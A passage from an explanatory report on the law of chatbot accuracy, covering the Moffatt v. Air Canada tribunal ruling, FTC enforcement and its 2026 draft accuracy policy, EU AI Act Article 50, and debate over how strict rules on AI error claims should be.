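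Moffatt then brought a claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada also hadn't explained why customers should check one part against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02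 with interest and fees.

Moffatt accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, which researchers define as over-reliance. A person can therefore over-rely on a chatbot without being careless.

The decision has a narrow reach. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms without providing a copy of them. And someone who asks an airline about its own refunds has more reason to trust the answer than someone who asks ChatGPT, which displays a notice that it can make mistakes. A court could reasonably decide a case about ChatGPT differently.

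### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC became more protective of AI companies under the second Trump administration, but it continued to act against false claims about what AI can do. It had announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases, in September 2024 under the previous administration. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration* reports that the campaign continued, and the FTC brought and finished the Workado case in 2025. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes continued action over ordinary marketing claims, including one that a conversational AI could replace customer service staff.

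The clearest reversal concerned Rytr, a company whose writing tools could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC objected that people could use the tools to write fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The director of its consumer protection bureau said it was wrong to condemn a technology just because someone could misuse it. In its new order, the FTC said that Rytr's services hadn't broken the law and that the old order "unduly burdens AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action under a White House plan for the agency to review its past AI orders. But the dispute was about possible misuse, so the decision didn't relax the rule that accuracy claims need evidence.

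In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a draft policy about AI companies that steer answers towards undisclosed aims, particularly ideological ones. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the draft treats hallucinations separately, because mistakes caused by technical limits generally don't raise the same concern. The draft would therefore do little about a chatbot that confidently gives someone the wrong tax deadline.

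In its draft, the FTC argues that advertising leads people to expect accurate and objective answers, and that a company can't undo this expectation in its terms of service. It also cites a report that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without fact-checking it. That figure probably comes from Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, which couldn't detect checks people made outside those conversations. Sayyed objects that the figure may show that people rely on AI, but not what they expect its makers to have trained it to do.

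A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the policy. They share the concern about accuracy, but argue that the policy rests on the false assumption that AI output is inherently neutral and reliable. A policy based on that assumption could add to overtrust by encouraging people to expect too much of chatbots.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. But Article 50 doesn't require companies to warn users about hallucinations or disclose how often a chatbot is wrong.

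The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A general chatbot that answers a question about a pension would normally not count as high-risk. Makers of general-purpose models must also document what their models can and can't do, but this information goes to regulators and to companies that build products on the models, not directly to the public.

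Consumer law can cover some of what the Act leaves out. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) describes the Italian investigations as an example of existing law complementing the Act.

### How strict should the rules be?

NAD argues that truthful advertising is especially important for AI because consumers may be unable to evaluate the claims themselves. The FTC adds that false claims make it harder for honest companies to reach customers. These arguments are strong when a company publishes a figure, because the company chose to make the claim and is usually in the best position to test it. Even Sayyed, who criticises much of the draft policy, accepts that the ordinary rules should apply to specific claims that someone could prove false.

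Critics are more worried about regulators judging chatbots' answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in its comment (EFF (2026)) that the draft policy would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Sayyed notes that a request for advice about a marriage has no single accurate answer. This is a good reason for regulators to limit themselves to factual claims, but it does little to protect a company that invents an error rate.

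Sayyed also notes that the FTC traditionally takes more care before acting against cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate. Many chatbots are cheap, and users can compare them. But he acknowledges that some answers are harder to evaluate. Someone who doesn't know the tax rules may never discover that a chatbot got them wrong, so competition won't necessarily correct such errors.

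Broad liability for wrong answers could also deprive people of useful ones. A company that had to pay for every mistake might stop its chatbot from discussing health or tax, even when people would find worse answers by searching the web. Advertising rules carry less of this risk because a company can comply by changing its claims without restricting the chatbot.

Companies can add visible warnings with little effort, but people can easily overlook them, as many participants in the German disclaimer experiment seem to have done. Warnings may also protect companies more than users. A clear disclosure can change what counts legally as a reasonable expectation, so a customer like Moffatt might have a weaker claim if the chatbot carried a prominent notice.

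Strict rules for numbers can also backfire, because a company can avoid them by replacing a specific error rate with a phrase like "expert-level", which tells users less. Regulators could instead require every chatbot maker to publish error rates, but someone would have to choose the test questions, and the results depend heavily on that choice.
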